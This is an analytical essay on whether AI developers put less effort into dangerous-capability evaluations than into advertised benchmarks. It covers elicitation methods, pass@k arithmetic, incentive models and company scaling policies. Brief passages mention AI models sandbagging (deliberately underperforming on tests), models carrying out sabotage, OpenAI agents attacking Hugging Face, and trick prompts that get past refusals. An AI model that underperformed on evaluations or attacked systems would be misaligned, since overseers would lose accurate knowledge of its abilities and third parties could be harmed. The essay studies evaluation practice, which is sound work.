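# Developers' incentives to under-elicit dangerous capabilities while showcasing general capabilities

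## How test effort changes a model's measured ability

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind run most of the tests used to decide whether their own AI models are dangerous. They also run and advertise the tests that show how good the same models are at ordinary work. Many people suspect that the companies put less effort into testing for danger than for usefulness, because a dangerous result brings costs and delay while a high general score helps sell the model. Some people answer that frightening results help sell models too. A test score depends heavily on the effort put into getting it, so judging this suspicion requires some knowledge of how the tests work.

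A hazard evaluation tests an ability that could cause severe harm. Much of the literature calls it a dangerous capability evaluation. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) used that term in an early proposal for such tests, which covered abilities including hacking, weapons acquisition and manipulation. For example, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests models with The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step hacking operation that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

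A general benchmark is a published test of broadly useful ability, such as coding or mathematics, whose scores developers advertise. SWE-Bench Pro, for instance, contains real software engineering problems and automatic tests that check the answers. Developers usually run these benchmarks on their own models. When OpenAI launched its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the technology news site TNW (2026) noted that all the benchmark numbers came from OpenAI and that nobody outside the company had reproduced them yet.

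Developers publish their safety test results in a system card, a report that accompanies the model. In its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI declared Astra its first model to reach the "Critical" level in cybersecurity. That level is a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which a company's policy or a law calls for stronger safeguards against misuse or theft, such as filters and restricted access. By OpenAI's account, such a model needs no step-by-step human help to discover new security flaws and turn them into working attacks on a wide range of "well-protected" systems, provided it has suitable tools and access. Whether a model meets this description therefore depends partly on the tools and access the tester gives it.

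### What elicitation consists of

Elicitation is the effort a tester makes to draw out a model's best performance on a task. Under-elicitation is testing with less effort than a capable user would apply, so the score understates what the model can do. The term doesn't imply a motive. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which elicitation techniques improved performance as much as increasing training compute five- to twentyfold would have.

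The easiest technique is a better prompt. GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, did much better on some problems when prompted to reason step by step, but Shevlane and colleagues note that researchers showed this only after the model had existed for many months. Anyone who tested its reasoning before then probably got too low a score, and had no way of knowing it.

Tools and the harness can matter far more. The harness, or scaffold, is the software that gives a model tools, memory and repeated turns. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a hacking benchmark on which OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of a class of memory errors called buffer overflows. A project called Naptime then put the same model in a new harness, and the model exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% with several attempts.

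Attempts can be fresh starts or repeated submissions within one run. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, an AISI study, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) let six models submit answers up to 999 times per run. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-knowledge questions, resubmission raised scores by 25 percentage points when the models learned after each try whether they were right, and by 9 points when they did not.

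A computing budget limits how many tokens (fragments of text) a model may read and write before the tester stops it. A larger budget lets the model explore more and fix more of its mistakes. AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures a model's hacking ability by the length of the tasks it completes 80% of the time, where length is the time a skilled human would need. For the best current models, this length rose from about 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million. No model that AISI tested finished The Last Ones with less than 30 million.

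A larger budget does not raise scores on every test, however. McFadyen and colleagues raised the budget well past the usual published level and gained about 12 points on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, though on only twelve problems and with wide variation between models. They gained only about 0.3 points on SWE-Bench Pro and on HealthBench, a medical benchmark. Scores on hacking tests can also stay flat. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports negligible improvement from a much larger budget for one unnamed model on the hacking benchmark Cybench. So a small budget does not by itself prove under-elicitation, and the tester has to raise it to see whether the score changes.

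Refusals can also hide what a model knows. Developers train models to decline dangerous requests, and a model that declines gets a low score even if it knows the answer. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1. Both answered 70–75% of a set of innocuous-looking chemistry questions correctly. When the researchers reworded the questions as requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make, GPT-4o complied with half of them and o1 with fewer than 15%. A tester who sent only the reworded requests would have concluded that o1 knew much less chemistry than GPT-4o. The underlying knowledge still matters because attackers may get past refusals with trick prompts or further training, or by stealing the model.

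For this reason some developers test a "helpful-only" version, which they have not trained to refuse. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that the helpful-only version of Claude Opus 5 fell well short of running an autonomous influence campaign. The released version refused, and its refusals alone could not have supported that finding. In September Anthropic reported that the helpful-only version of a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1, scored within the range Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. The test appeared to be saturated, meaning too easy to separate strong models.

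The most demanding technique is task-specific fine-tuning, in which the tester trains the model further on examples of the dangerous task. Barnett and Thiergart list this and access to models without safety training among the advantages that evaluators may have over attackers, as long as nobody steals or publishes the model. However, testers can't train a model on examples of an attack that hasn't been invented yet.

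### Why a score is a lower bound

Success on a task shows that a model can do it, but a model that fails with one prompt, harness and budget might succeed with others. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that tests can establish a lower bound on ability but never an upper bound, because there is no principled way to tell whether elicitation is as good as it can be. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a claim about ability that leaves out the elicitation is a claim about a testing configuration.

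This especially weakens rule-out claims, in which a developer says test results show that a model is below a capability threshold. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), current tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability, and most risk evaluations lean towards underestimating the worst case. But a rule-out claim need not cover everything a model could conceivably do. For misuse by people, Barnett and Thiergart grant that evaluators need only find the capabilities people could elicit. Evaluators therefore have to be better at elicitation than the likely attacker, which is feasible if the attacker is an amateur and much harder if it is a state.

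The lower bound also holds only for the tasks in the test. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, argue that benchmarks can understate real-world ability but can also overstate it, because developers can optimise for any task precise enough to grade automatically, and test questions leak into training data. Luck can also inflate a score, so McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as within a model's ability only if the model solved it in at least two of five runs. The principle still holds with these reservations. AISI advises testers to plot the score against the budget. If the curve is still rising when the test stops, the reported score is a lower bound and the model's ceiling is higher.

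### How the number of attempts decides the verdict

Suppose a model solves each task in a hacking test in 10% of attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance that it fails ten in a row is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so it has about a 65% chance of solving a given task at least once in ten attempts. The share of tasks that a model solves at least once in k attempts is called pass@k. If the developer's policy sets a capability threshold at 50%, the model's expected score is below the threshold with one attempt per task and above it with ten.

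| Attempts (k) | pass@k | Verdict at a 50% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | below |
| 3 | 27% | below |
| 6 | 47% | below |
| 7 | 52% | above |
| 10 | 65% | above |

The model is the same in every row, so the choice of k determines whether it reaches the threshold. If a policy sets a threshold of 50% without specifying k, the tester decides the result.

The example assumes that every task is equally hard for the model. If the model instead always solves the same tenth of the tasks and never solves the rest, its score is 10% whether it gets one attempt or a thousand. When the single-attempt average is 10%, ten independent attempts can raise the expected score to at most 65%, and scores on real tests will usually be lower. A tester therefore can't calculate pass@10 from the single-attempt average and has to run the attempts.

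The right number of attempts, k, depends on how much a failed attempt would harm the attacker and whether he can recognise success. Hacking suits large values of k because attempts are cheap and it is clear whether an exploit has worked. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study with the security company Irregular, puts the average cost of a run with a 50-million-token budget at around $10, so ten attempts would cost about $100. But a person following a model's instructions in a laboratory may not learn for weeks which of ten answers was correct. McFadyen and colleagues saw something similar on HealthBench, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one, so counting the best submission overstated their ability. Kapoor and colleagues recommend reporting pass@k at large k, or success per dollar, alongside the best result.

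The same arithmetic applies to safeguards. In one test of resistance to trick prompts, OpenAI counts Astra as successful only if it withstands all n attacks. A model with a 90% chance of withstanding each attack would have only a 35% chance of withstanding ten independent attacks.

Developers base their verdicts on more than one test score, but some verdicts are close enough that test effort could affect them. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that its model Mythos 5 did not cross the threshold for help with novel chemical or biological weapons, but said this judgment was much less clear than for earlier models.

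### Three causes of a low score

A developer might deliberately test weakly, choosing one attempt or a small budget while knowing that more would raise the score. Shevlane and colleagues foresaw a related abuse, in which a developer trains a model specifically to pass outside audits, and compared it to Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests. Weak testing would be harder to prove because the only evidence would be an ordinary test with modest settings.

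The second possible cause is neglect, where strong testing is expensive and nobody gets round to it. At AISI's average of $10 a run, five attempts at each of the 71 tasks in its hacking suite would cost about $3,550, which is little for a company that trains frontier models. Longer tests cost more. Kapoor and colleagues put the cost of one Anthropic experiment, in which Claude agents built a compiler (a program that translates code into a form a machine can run), at about $20,000. Costs also climb steeply at high scores, because each doubling of the budget in AISI's hacking tests added about the same number of points. Staff time is probably scarcer than money, because somebody has to build the harness and find out why runs fail.

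The third cause is that finding a model's best performance is hard even for people who try. AISI, which calls elicitation "part science, part craft", used to estimate the growth of hacking ability from tests capped at 2.5 million tokens. When it raised the cap to 50 million, the trend for models of the past year was about 60% steeper. AISI doesn't sell models, so it had no commercial reason to underestimate them. The lower cap was also a reasonable choice when testers adopted it, because extra tokens rarely changed results until late 2025.

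All three causes lie with the tester. They differ from sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test. A model might sandbag on human instruction or by its own choice, according to the Anthropic risk report that Kumari describes in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*.

A low hazard score alone is not enough to identify its cause. An outside party that re-tests an ability the developer has already reported on can find that the developer missed something, but not why. It is more informative to check whether the same developer puts less effort into hazard evaluations than into general benchmarks. The difficulty of elicitation should lower both kinds of score, so a consistent gap in effort would need another explanation. Motive could explain it, but so could the fact that hazard evaluations need versions of the model that do not refuse, and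 methods that testers cannot safely share. Effort also varies among general benchmarks. McFadyen and colleagues estimate that published tests allow up to about 16 million tokens per task on SWE-Bench Pro and about 64,000 on Humanity's Last Exam.

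## The argument that firms gain from low hazard scores, and the rival argument

The suspicion that developers test weakly for dangerous capabilities makes sense only if a bad result would hurt the developer, the developer can decide how thoroughly to test, and outsiders see little of the testing.

### The case for suspicion

A high hazard score hurts a company only if the company has to act on it. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, finds that most company policies set capability thresholds and compare test results with them. Crossing a threshold can mean more engineers, tighter security, fewer customers or a later release. Thorough testing also takes time even when it finds nothing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that a company that delays a release for more tests risks losing market share to less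 cautious competitors. It adds that many of the possible harms fall on third parties and are hard to trace to their source, so the developer may never bear the consequences of a danger it missed.

The rival argument is that high hazard scores have few consequences for developers. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, a critical review of published safety tests, accuses developers of under-elicitation but says test results are unlikely to affect safeguards or release decisions much in practice. If that's right, companies gain little from low scores and have less incentive to test weakly than it seems.

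Developers' control over test effort is harder to dispute, since they choose the harness, the budget and the number of attempts. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes a "structural conflict of interest" in companies that pursue capability, speed and market position while also deciding when their own systems are too risky to release. The conflict includes pressure on safety teams to narrow their work or approve a model early. A launch date can also shorten testing even if nobody orders a weak test.

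Outsiders have trouble checking what a low hazard score means. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025), a survey of companies' safety reporting, found inconsistent methods and few reports with results from both before and after the developer added safeguards, so readers often can't tell whether a model lacks dangerous knowledge or refuses to share it. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores companies on what they disclose, gave them 32% for disclosure about risks, and they disclosed more about capabilities. The index also gives a commercial reason for publishing test results, which help a company market its products as more capable than its competitors'.

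That reason applies most directly to general benchmarks. AI Frontiers' *Smokescreen* relays reports that Meta may have submitted a specially tuned version of a model to a benchmark and released a different one. If so, Meta put extra work into raising its general score. Looking equally hard for the best set-up on a hazard evaluation could have brought it obligations instead of customers.

Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) make the argument most fully in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*. They reviewed 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024, nine of them on safety evaluations, and considered what the companies stood to gain from each kind of research. They concluded that companies might have incentives to make their tests less rigorous than they should be, so that their systems are less likely to fail. Companies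 might also prefer to develop the tests themselves. That could be harmless, such as if they wanted tests that fit their existing working methods, but it could also produce tests that look rigorous and are easy to pass.

Hiring outside testers is only a partial solution, in their view. A company can choose whichever tester has the easier test, so testers may be lenient to win work, as some accountants have been when auditing the firms that pay them. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, a forum essay, goes further and claims that evaluation organisations sometimes have reason to side with AI companies against regulation. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025), written by economists, suggests that AI firms might manipulate the information they share, much as financial firms tend to game the stress tests regulators use to check whether those firms could survive a crisis.

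These are all arguments about what companies would gain, not observed cases of a developer weakening a hazard evaluation to get a low score. Delaney and colleagues deliberately left out company leaders' values, although they note that all three companies were founded partly to reduce large-scale risks from AI. They also give a selfish reason to test well. Hazard evaluation often involves making a model better at the task, through fine-tuning or a harness, and this may teach the company how to build a better product.

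### A worked example

The figures in this example are hypothetical. Suppose a developer can run a weak hazard evaluation, which has a 20% chance of showing that the model crosses a capability threshold, or a strong one, which has a 60% chance. That finding would cost the developer $100m in safeguards and lost sales, and the strong evaluation costs $2m more to run. Because the strong evaluation is 40 percentage points more likely to produce the finding, choosing it raises the developer's expected costs by 0.4 × $100m + $2m, or $42m.

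Nearly all of this cost comes from the test result, so the developer would still expect to lose $40m if someone else paid for the testing.

A developer that tests weakly risks having an outside tester, a leak or an accident later expose what it missed. Suppose strong testing lowers the chance of exposure by 30 percentage points. Exposure then has to cost the developer more than $140m to deter weak testing, since 0.3 × $140m is $42m. If outsiders rarely check and strong testing lowers the chance by only 10 points, the figure rises to $420m. The incentive to test weakly therefore depends a good deal on how likely outsiders are to check.

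Now suppose that crossing also brings $120m in publicity and sales. Each crossing is worth a net $20m, and strong testing gains the developer 0.4 × $20m − $2m, or $6m, even with no risk of exposure. The general formula is

gain from strong testing = Δp × (B − C) + Δe × L − T

where Δp is the rise in the chance of crossing, B the benefit of crossing, C its cost, Δe the fall in the chance of exposure, L the loss from exposure and T the cost of the extra testing. With no risk of exposure, the gain turns positive once the benefit passes $105m. Smaller amounts can do it together. A benefit of $50m and an exposure loss of $100m make strong testing worth $8m to the developer, although neither would be enough alone.

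Whether firms gain more from low or high hazard scores depends on quantities that outsiders mostly can't observe. The argument that they gain from low scores assumes that crossing a hazard threshold brings little benefit, and its critics dispute that assumption.

### Danger as publicity

In *The AI Eval Political Economy*, Anton Leicht argues that alarming results advertise a model's power. A finding that a model could help with hacking or biological weapons implies that it is good at computing or biology. Leicht thinks it obvious that testers' reports of worrying planning ability help OpenAI's claims to be on track for artificial general intelligence. Developers can amplify such findings by choosing which testers get access to the model and which results to feature in the system card. Dramatic findings also get more attention from journalists and on social media, which gives independent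 testers reasons to look for them.

Leicht adds that these results had no tangible effect on release. When he wrote, no jurisdiction required a new model to achieve specific test results before release, and voluntary commitments were often vague. In the worked example's terms, a developer lost almost nothing by crossing the threshold, so even a little publicity would have made strong testing worthwhile.

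However, a developer may be able to get the publicity from an alarming finding without the cost of crossing a threshold. It could publish a striking demonstration of hacking and still conclude that the model is below the threshold. If the demonstration alone earned the full $120m, crossing the threshold would add only the $100m cost. The most profitable result would then be an alarming one just below the threshold, and both arguments would be true of the same company. Leicht's examples fit this reading fairly well, as he describes developers using "somewhat scary" results.

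Some customers want the dangerous ability itself. A company that defends computer networks needs to find its own security flaws before attackers do, and a model that scores well on hacking tests can help. A high hacking score can therefore attract this customer, as a high score on a general benchmark would. It is harder to think of a buyer who would pay more for a model because it can help an amateur make a biological weapon, although a drug company might value the underlying knowledge of biology. If sales affect how much effort developers put into these tests, they will probably try harder on hacking than on biological weapons.

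Concern for reputation could encourage either rigorous or easy tests. Delaney and colleagues expect companies with a good reputation for safety to attract more customers and better staff, and a credible test helps to earn that reputation. But a failed test might damage it, which makes an easy test attractive as long as nobody recognises it as easy.

Liability, the duty to pay for harm, also creates mixed incentives. A company that expects to pay for accidents gains by finding a danger before release, but if it then releases the model anyway, a court might use the finding as evidence against it. Participants in the workshop reported in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) suggested safe-harbour rules, which would protect companies that disclose risks, because companies may otherwise have strong reasons to suppress what they know.

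### What formal models conclude

The oldest relevant model, which is not about AI, comes from Polinsky and Shavell (2010), *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*. They asked whether requiring firms to publish safety findings makes them look for fewer. In their model, a firm doesn't know how harmful its product is but can pay to find out. Buyers know the average risk of such products but can't tell whether a firm that discloses nothing has tested.

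Some invented figures that fit their set-up illustrate this. A firm would earn $25m if buyers knew its product was harmless, $9m if they knew it was harmful, and $16m if they assumed average risk. The product is equally likely to be harmless or harmful. If the firm must publish whatever it finds, it earns $17m on average by testing and $16m by not testing, so the test is worth $1m. If it may withhold results, it publishes good ones and hides bad ones. Buyers are then suspicious of silent firms, but only to a degree, because many of those firms haven't tested. When half of all firms test and demand falls steadily with price and expected harm, a silent firm earns about $13.4m. A firm that tests has an equal chance of earning $25m or $13.4m, an average of about $19.2m. That is about $5.8m more than it would earn without testing. A firm whose test costs $3m would therefore run it only if it were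 allowed to hide the result.

Polinsky and Shavell conclude that either compulsory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society, because compulsory disclosure gives buyers more of what firms know but leaves firms knowing less. This holds when firms have no liability and under a negligence rule, where they pay only if they were careless. Under strict liability, firms pay for all harm regardless of care, so buyers expect full compensation and don't need to know the risk. The two disclosure rules then have the same effect.

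The problem would disappear if the government could perfectly regulate testing as well as disclosure, but regulators know too little to do that. Polinsky and Shavell give the example of American bicycle makers, who had to test their brakes for a 150-pound rider but not for a heavier one. A rule that requires a hazard evaluation without fixing the budget or the number of attempts leaves a similar gap.

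Their model differs from AI testing in two ways. First, its tests reveal the risk exactly, so a firm can skip a test but can't run a weak one and report the result. Second, the people at risk are the buyers, who pay less for a dangerous product. With AI, the victims may not be buyers, and the penalty for a bad result comes mostly from policies and laws. Still, the reasoning applies to any rule that penalizes firms for what they find but doesn't require them to look.

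In *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) model how well tests detect dangerous capabilities. They put danger on a single scale, assume that tests never raise a false alarm, and use the highest level detected as the estimate. This makes every estimate a lower bound. If the tests detect danger at a constant rate k, there is an e^(−kd) chance that they have missed a threshold when the AI model is a distance d beyond it. The average underestimate settles at about 1/k, so halving the tests' sensitivity doubles it. In one of their examples, danger runs from 0 to 10 with a threshold at 5, and the weaker of two sets of tests has just under a 10% chance of failing to detect that the AI model has crossed the threshold. When those tests become much less sensitive above level 6, the chance rises to 40%.

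Bova and colleagues then simulate competition between developers. Early investment in tests keeps the estimate accurate for a time, but models outgrow the tests and the underestimate grows quickly, perhaps after everyone has come to trust the estimates. Because the simulation assumes that investment falls, it warns of what would happen if competition cut testing but isn't evidence that competition does so. They also list motivated reasoning as a barrier, where people dismiss a warning as a false alarm and put their remaining effort into justifying the dismissal. They think this is common under tight deadlines. It falls somewhere between deliberately weak testing and neglect, and outsiders probably couldn't distinguish it from either.

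*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023), an earlier paper by the same three researchers, models the pay of private regulators who check AI companies for a government. Good checking costs a regulator 1 unit more than poor checking and catches 60% of unsafe companies, while poor checking catches none. Companies see how good their regulator is before they decide whether to be safe.

Suppose the government pays regulators a bounty of 1.2 units for each unsafe company they catch. Companies facing a good regulator behave safely, so that regulator collects no bounty and loses 1 unit, while a poor regulator breaks even. Regulators learn to check poorly, and companies remain unsafe. If the government instead pays every regulator 1.2 units and takes the money back from those who miss an unsafe company, a good regulator earns 0.2 units and a poor one earns nothing. Good checking persists under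 this rule, which Bova and colleagues call a vigilant incentive, but the government must be able to discover the misses on its own. The model also matches companies with regulators, so it leaves out companies that seek out a lenient one, a worry Delaney and colleagues raised.

Two other models concern investment in safety and bear on testing only indirectly. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, study a developer of a general model and a specialist firm that adapts it. A weak safety minimum for the specialist alone can make the final product less safe, because the developer cuts its own safety spending and leaves the specialist to meet the standard. Well-placed minimums for both can leave both better off. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), by contrast, one provider serves several competing firms, accidents cost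 money, and the pursuit of profit can lead both the provider and its customers to invest in safety. That conclusion applies best to accidents that hurt paying customers, because an attack on a stranger by someone misusing the model may cost the provider nothing.

### What outsiders would find if nobody had a motive

Suppose a developer and nine outside teams test the same model for the same dangerous ability. They are equally skilled, but their scores differ because of luck and small choices of method. Each of the ten is equally likely to get the highest score, so there is a 90% chance that at least one outsider scores higher than the developer. With n outsiders, the chance is n/(n+1), which is 50% for one and 80% for four. This calculation assumes that the scores are independent and that no two are the same.

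Outsiders will therefore eventually get higher hazard scores from most developers' models than the developers did, even if the developers tested honestly and well. A team that finds more than the developer did also has a more publishable result than a team that finds the same. Outsiders also often benefit from testing later, with newer methods.

The size of the gap between outsiders' scores and the developer's is more informative than its existence. If equally skilled teams' scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 4 points, the best of nine outsiders will beat the developer by about 6 points on average, so a gap of that size needs no special explanation, but one of 30 points does. Careful testers' scores can vary widely, though. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, show experimentally that reported performance can depend strongly on the assumptions an evaluator builds into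 the analysis.

On general benchmarks, the same arithmetic favours the developer. If it tries nine set-ups and publishes the best result, it has a 90% chance of beating a single outside run, provided the set-ups vary as much as the teams do. A sceptic who compared the two kinds of test would see outsiders keep exceeding the developer's hazard scores but fail to reach its advertised ones, as one would expect if the company tested less thoroughly for danger than for usefulness.

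Yet the pattern can appear even when the developer puts the same effort into both kinds of test. Suppose it tries nine set-ups on each and publishes its best result. If its hazard score is compared with the best of nine outside runs, the outside score is higher half the time. If its general benchmark score is compared with a single outside run, the outside score is higher only 10% of the time. The difference comes entirely from using the best of nine outside runs in one case and a single run in the other. A fair comparison would use the same kind of outside result for both and count how many set-ups the developer tried on each.

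### Telling the explanations apart

*AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* says companies share too little for outsiders to tell how bad the under-elicitation is. Some observations would still favour one explanation over another. A company that wants low scores has most to gain when a model is near a costly threshold, whereas neglect should be about as common far from a threshold as close to it. If outsiders show that an easy change raises the score, a company that had overlooked it should adopt it. If the cause is difficulty, testers with nothing to sell should struggle as much as developers do.

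The answer may also differ between tests at the same company, since a developer could advertise its model's hacking ability and neglect its biology tests. The table shows what we would expect if each explanation were the main one.

| Main explanation | Developer's effort on hazard evaluations | What outsiders find | Most telling sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motive: the developer wants a low score | Lower than on general benchmarks, above all near costly thresholds | Much higher scores, some of them over the threshold | Effort stays low after outsiders demonstrate a cheap improvement |
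| Neglect: nobody gets round to strong testing | Lower where tests are expensive or staff are short, whether or not a threshold is near | Higher scores from ordinary changes, such as a larger budget | The developer adopts the changes once it knows of them |
| Difficulty: good elicitation is hard | About the same as on general benchmarks | Higher scores mainly from methods invented later | Testers with no commercial interest miss the same abilities |
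| Danger as publicity: the developer wants an alarming score | High for abilities that impress people or sell, such as hacking | Scores close to the developer's, or lower | The developer announces high hazard ratings prominently and uses them in marketing |

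## What a high hazard score obliges a developer to do

People who suspect that developers test weakly for dangerous capabilities assume that developers face a heavy burden when a model crosses a capability threshold. Leicht thought the burden was almost nothing, but company policies and the laws have changed since he wrote.

In September 2023, Anthropic published the first policy that tied safeguards to capability thresholds. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months, according to Anthropic (2026). Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, count eleven companies that had followed Anthropic by early 2026.

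### What each threshold triggers

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since July, has four thresholds. For each one, Anthropic lists the safeguards it plans to adopt regardless of what its rivals do, and a stricter set it recommends for the whole industry.

| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Known types of chemical or biological weapon: the model significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use them | Keep current protections, including filters on dangerous requests, controls on who may bypass them, and security against theft | A strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
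| Novel chemical or biological weapons: the model can replace scarce, world-leading specialists | Extend protections of that strength to more uses, and advise policymakers on the worst threats | The same argument for well-funded attackers, which probably requires security against theft by states |
| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings: a model that people rely on heavily could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe more likely | Describe the model's abilities, tendencies and monitoring in public risk reports | A strong argument that models won't carry out such sabotage |
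| Automated research: the model can replace Anthropic's whole research staff, or AI dramatically speeds up AI progress | Ambitious security research, full records of AI development, closer study of model behaviour, and outside review of risk reports | A strong argument that users, employees and the models themselves won't cause a catastrophe |

Anthropic already does much of what the middle column lists. It has run the protections in the first row since May 2025, at what it calls "reasonable costs" to the company. In April 2026 it announced that it had launched the security research projects in the last row.

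Hacking has no row in the table. Version 3.0, the February 2026 rewrite, removed radiological and nuclear weapons and references to hacking. The old policy had listed hacking for assessment without making it a formal category. Williams and Freund found no explanation for the removals and suggest that Anthropic may now think these risks are unlikely to end in catastrophe. Anthropic can still restrict a model that is good at hacking, but its scaling policy doesn't oblige it to.

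OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, rewritten in April 2025, sets thresholds for hacking, biological and chemical weapons, and AI that improves itself. A model rated "High" could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and one rated "Critical" could open unprecedented ones. According to The Decoder, a High model needs safeguards before release, while a Critical model needs them during development. A Critical rating therefore costs OpenAI money before it can sell the model.

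In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and early evidence suggested that Astra might be Critical at hacking. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the "great cost and delays to frontier research" that followed. The company paused one kind of training for two weeks on the models it planned to release next, and kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold. It estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing being monitored, or about $20m for every $100m spent on running the models.

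Only part of this resulted from the high score. OpenAI monitors training and tests that involve tools for every model at least as capable as its earlier model Sol, whatever the model's rating. Astra's suspected Critical rating led OpenAI to extend that monitoring to all use of the model with tools and to apply the strictest security rules. On 18 August, many Astra workloads had yet to move to systems that met those rules. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) confirmed that the company's stricter safety requirements were slowing releases, but attributed the changes to the Hugging Face attack, not to a test score.

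Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also ties safeguards to thresholds, which the company calls critical capability levels.

### Who decides that a model has crossed

Most of these thresholds are not numerical, so someone has to judge whether a model "significantly" helps an amateur or can stand in for a specialist. At Anthropic, internal experts draft the assessment and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of the policy, make the final decision. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of the directors, normally learn of the decision afterwards. The report needs their approval only if Anthropic's case for going ahead rests heavily on the danger that other companies' models already pose.

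The Decoder reports that OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, but management decides. OpenAI says a committee of its foundation's board may oversee these decisions. In both companies, then, the people who make the final decision are also responsible for revenue.

A numerical threshold still requires judgement. Anthropic's threshold for automated research includes a doubling in the pace of AI progress. In Anthropic's example, growth in computing and better methods each contribute a factor of three in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain. At double the pace, one year would bring two years' progress, or an 81-fold gain. Anthropic must also find it plausible that automation caused much of the increase, which it can't determine from a test score.

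Anthropic admits that its thresholds have been harder to apply than it expected. Its models now pass most of the quick biology tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't show that the risk is high either. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and stronger models were available by the time such studies finished. Anthropic says it applied the safeguards anyway in these doubtful cases. That counts against the simplest version of the suspicion that developers under-elicit dangerous capabilities to avoid safeguards, because a company set on avoiding them could have used the doubt as a reason to wait.

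*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded twelve companies' policies and found discretion of this kind nearly everywhere. It used 65 weighted criteria, adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, in four groups: finding risks, analysing them, treating them, and governing the whole process. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would score 54%. Its lowest group score would be 39%, for risk analysis, which covers thresholds.

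Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Most used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development, and seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. Stelling and colleagues graded written commitments, so a company with a vague policy could still be careful in practice. Their scores also predate Anthropic's rewrite. But a vague policy makes a high hazard score less burdensome for the company, because outsiders can't show that it has broken a promise.

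### How Anthropic dropped the pledge to pause

Anthropic's old rule was much stricter. The May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy a model only if the model's abilities were far enough below the thresholds or the stronger safeguards were in place. Anthropic also described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate protection, which implied that it would stop if it couldn't provide that protection.

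Version 3.0 removed that language. Anthropic gave three reasons: evidence about danger was too ambiguous to persuade others, the political climate had turned against regulation, and a company acting alone might be unable to implement the highest safeguards. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND that says security against the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible".

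Williams and Freund relay a further justification: under the old policy, a high enough rating would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that a model had reached it. This is unusually good evidence that such an incentive exists, since it comes from the company that had it. But the incentive described is about what Anthropic declared, and the account doesn't show that anyone weakened a test.

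The pledge always had an exception. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version widened the exception to cases where another developer had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic might then lower its own safeguards and press the US government to act.

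Other companies have also left room to change their safeguards depending on what competitors do. Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Google DeepMind said in the February 2025 version of its framework that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether others adopted them too.

Anthropic used to commit to strong future safeguards, which it could lower if rivals had none. It now commits to weaker ones and promises more in two situations. If it is clearly ahead of everyone else, it will delay development until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses the lead. If all its leading competitors can make that case, it will delay until it can too. Both promises apply only to models that cross the automated research threshold, so a high biology score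 does not trigger them. Anthropic says it may also choose to pause in other circumstances.

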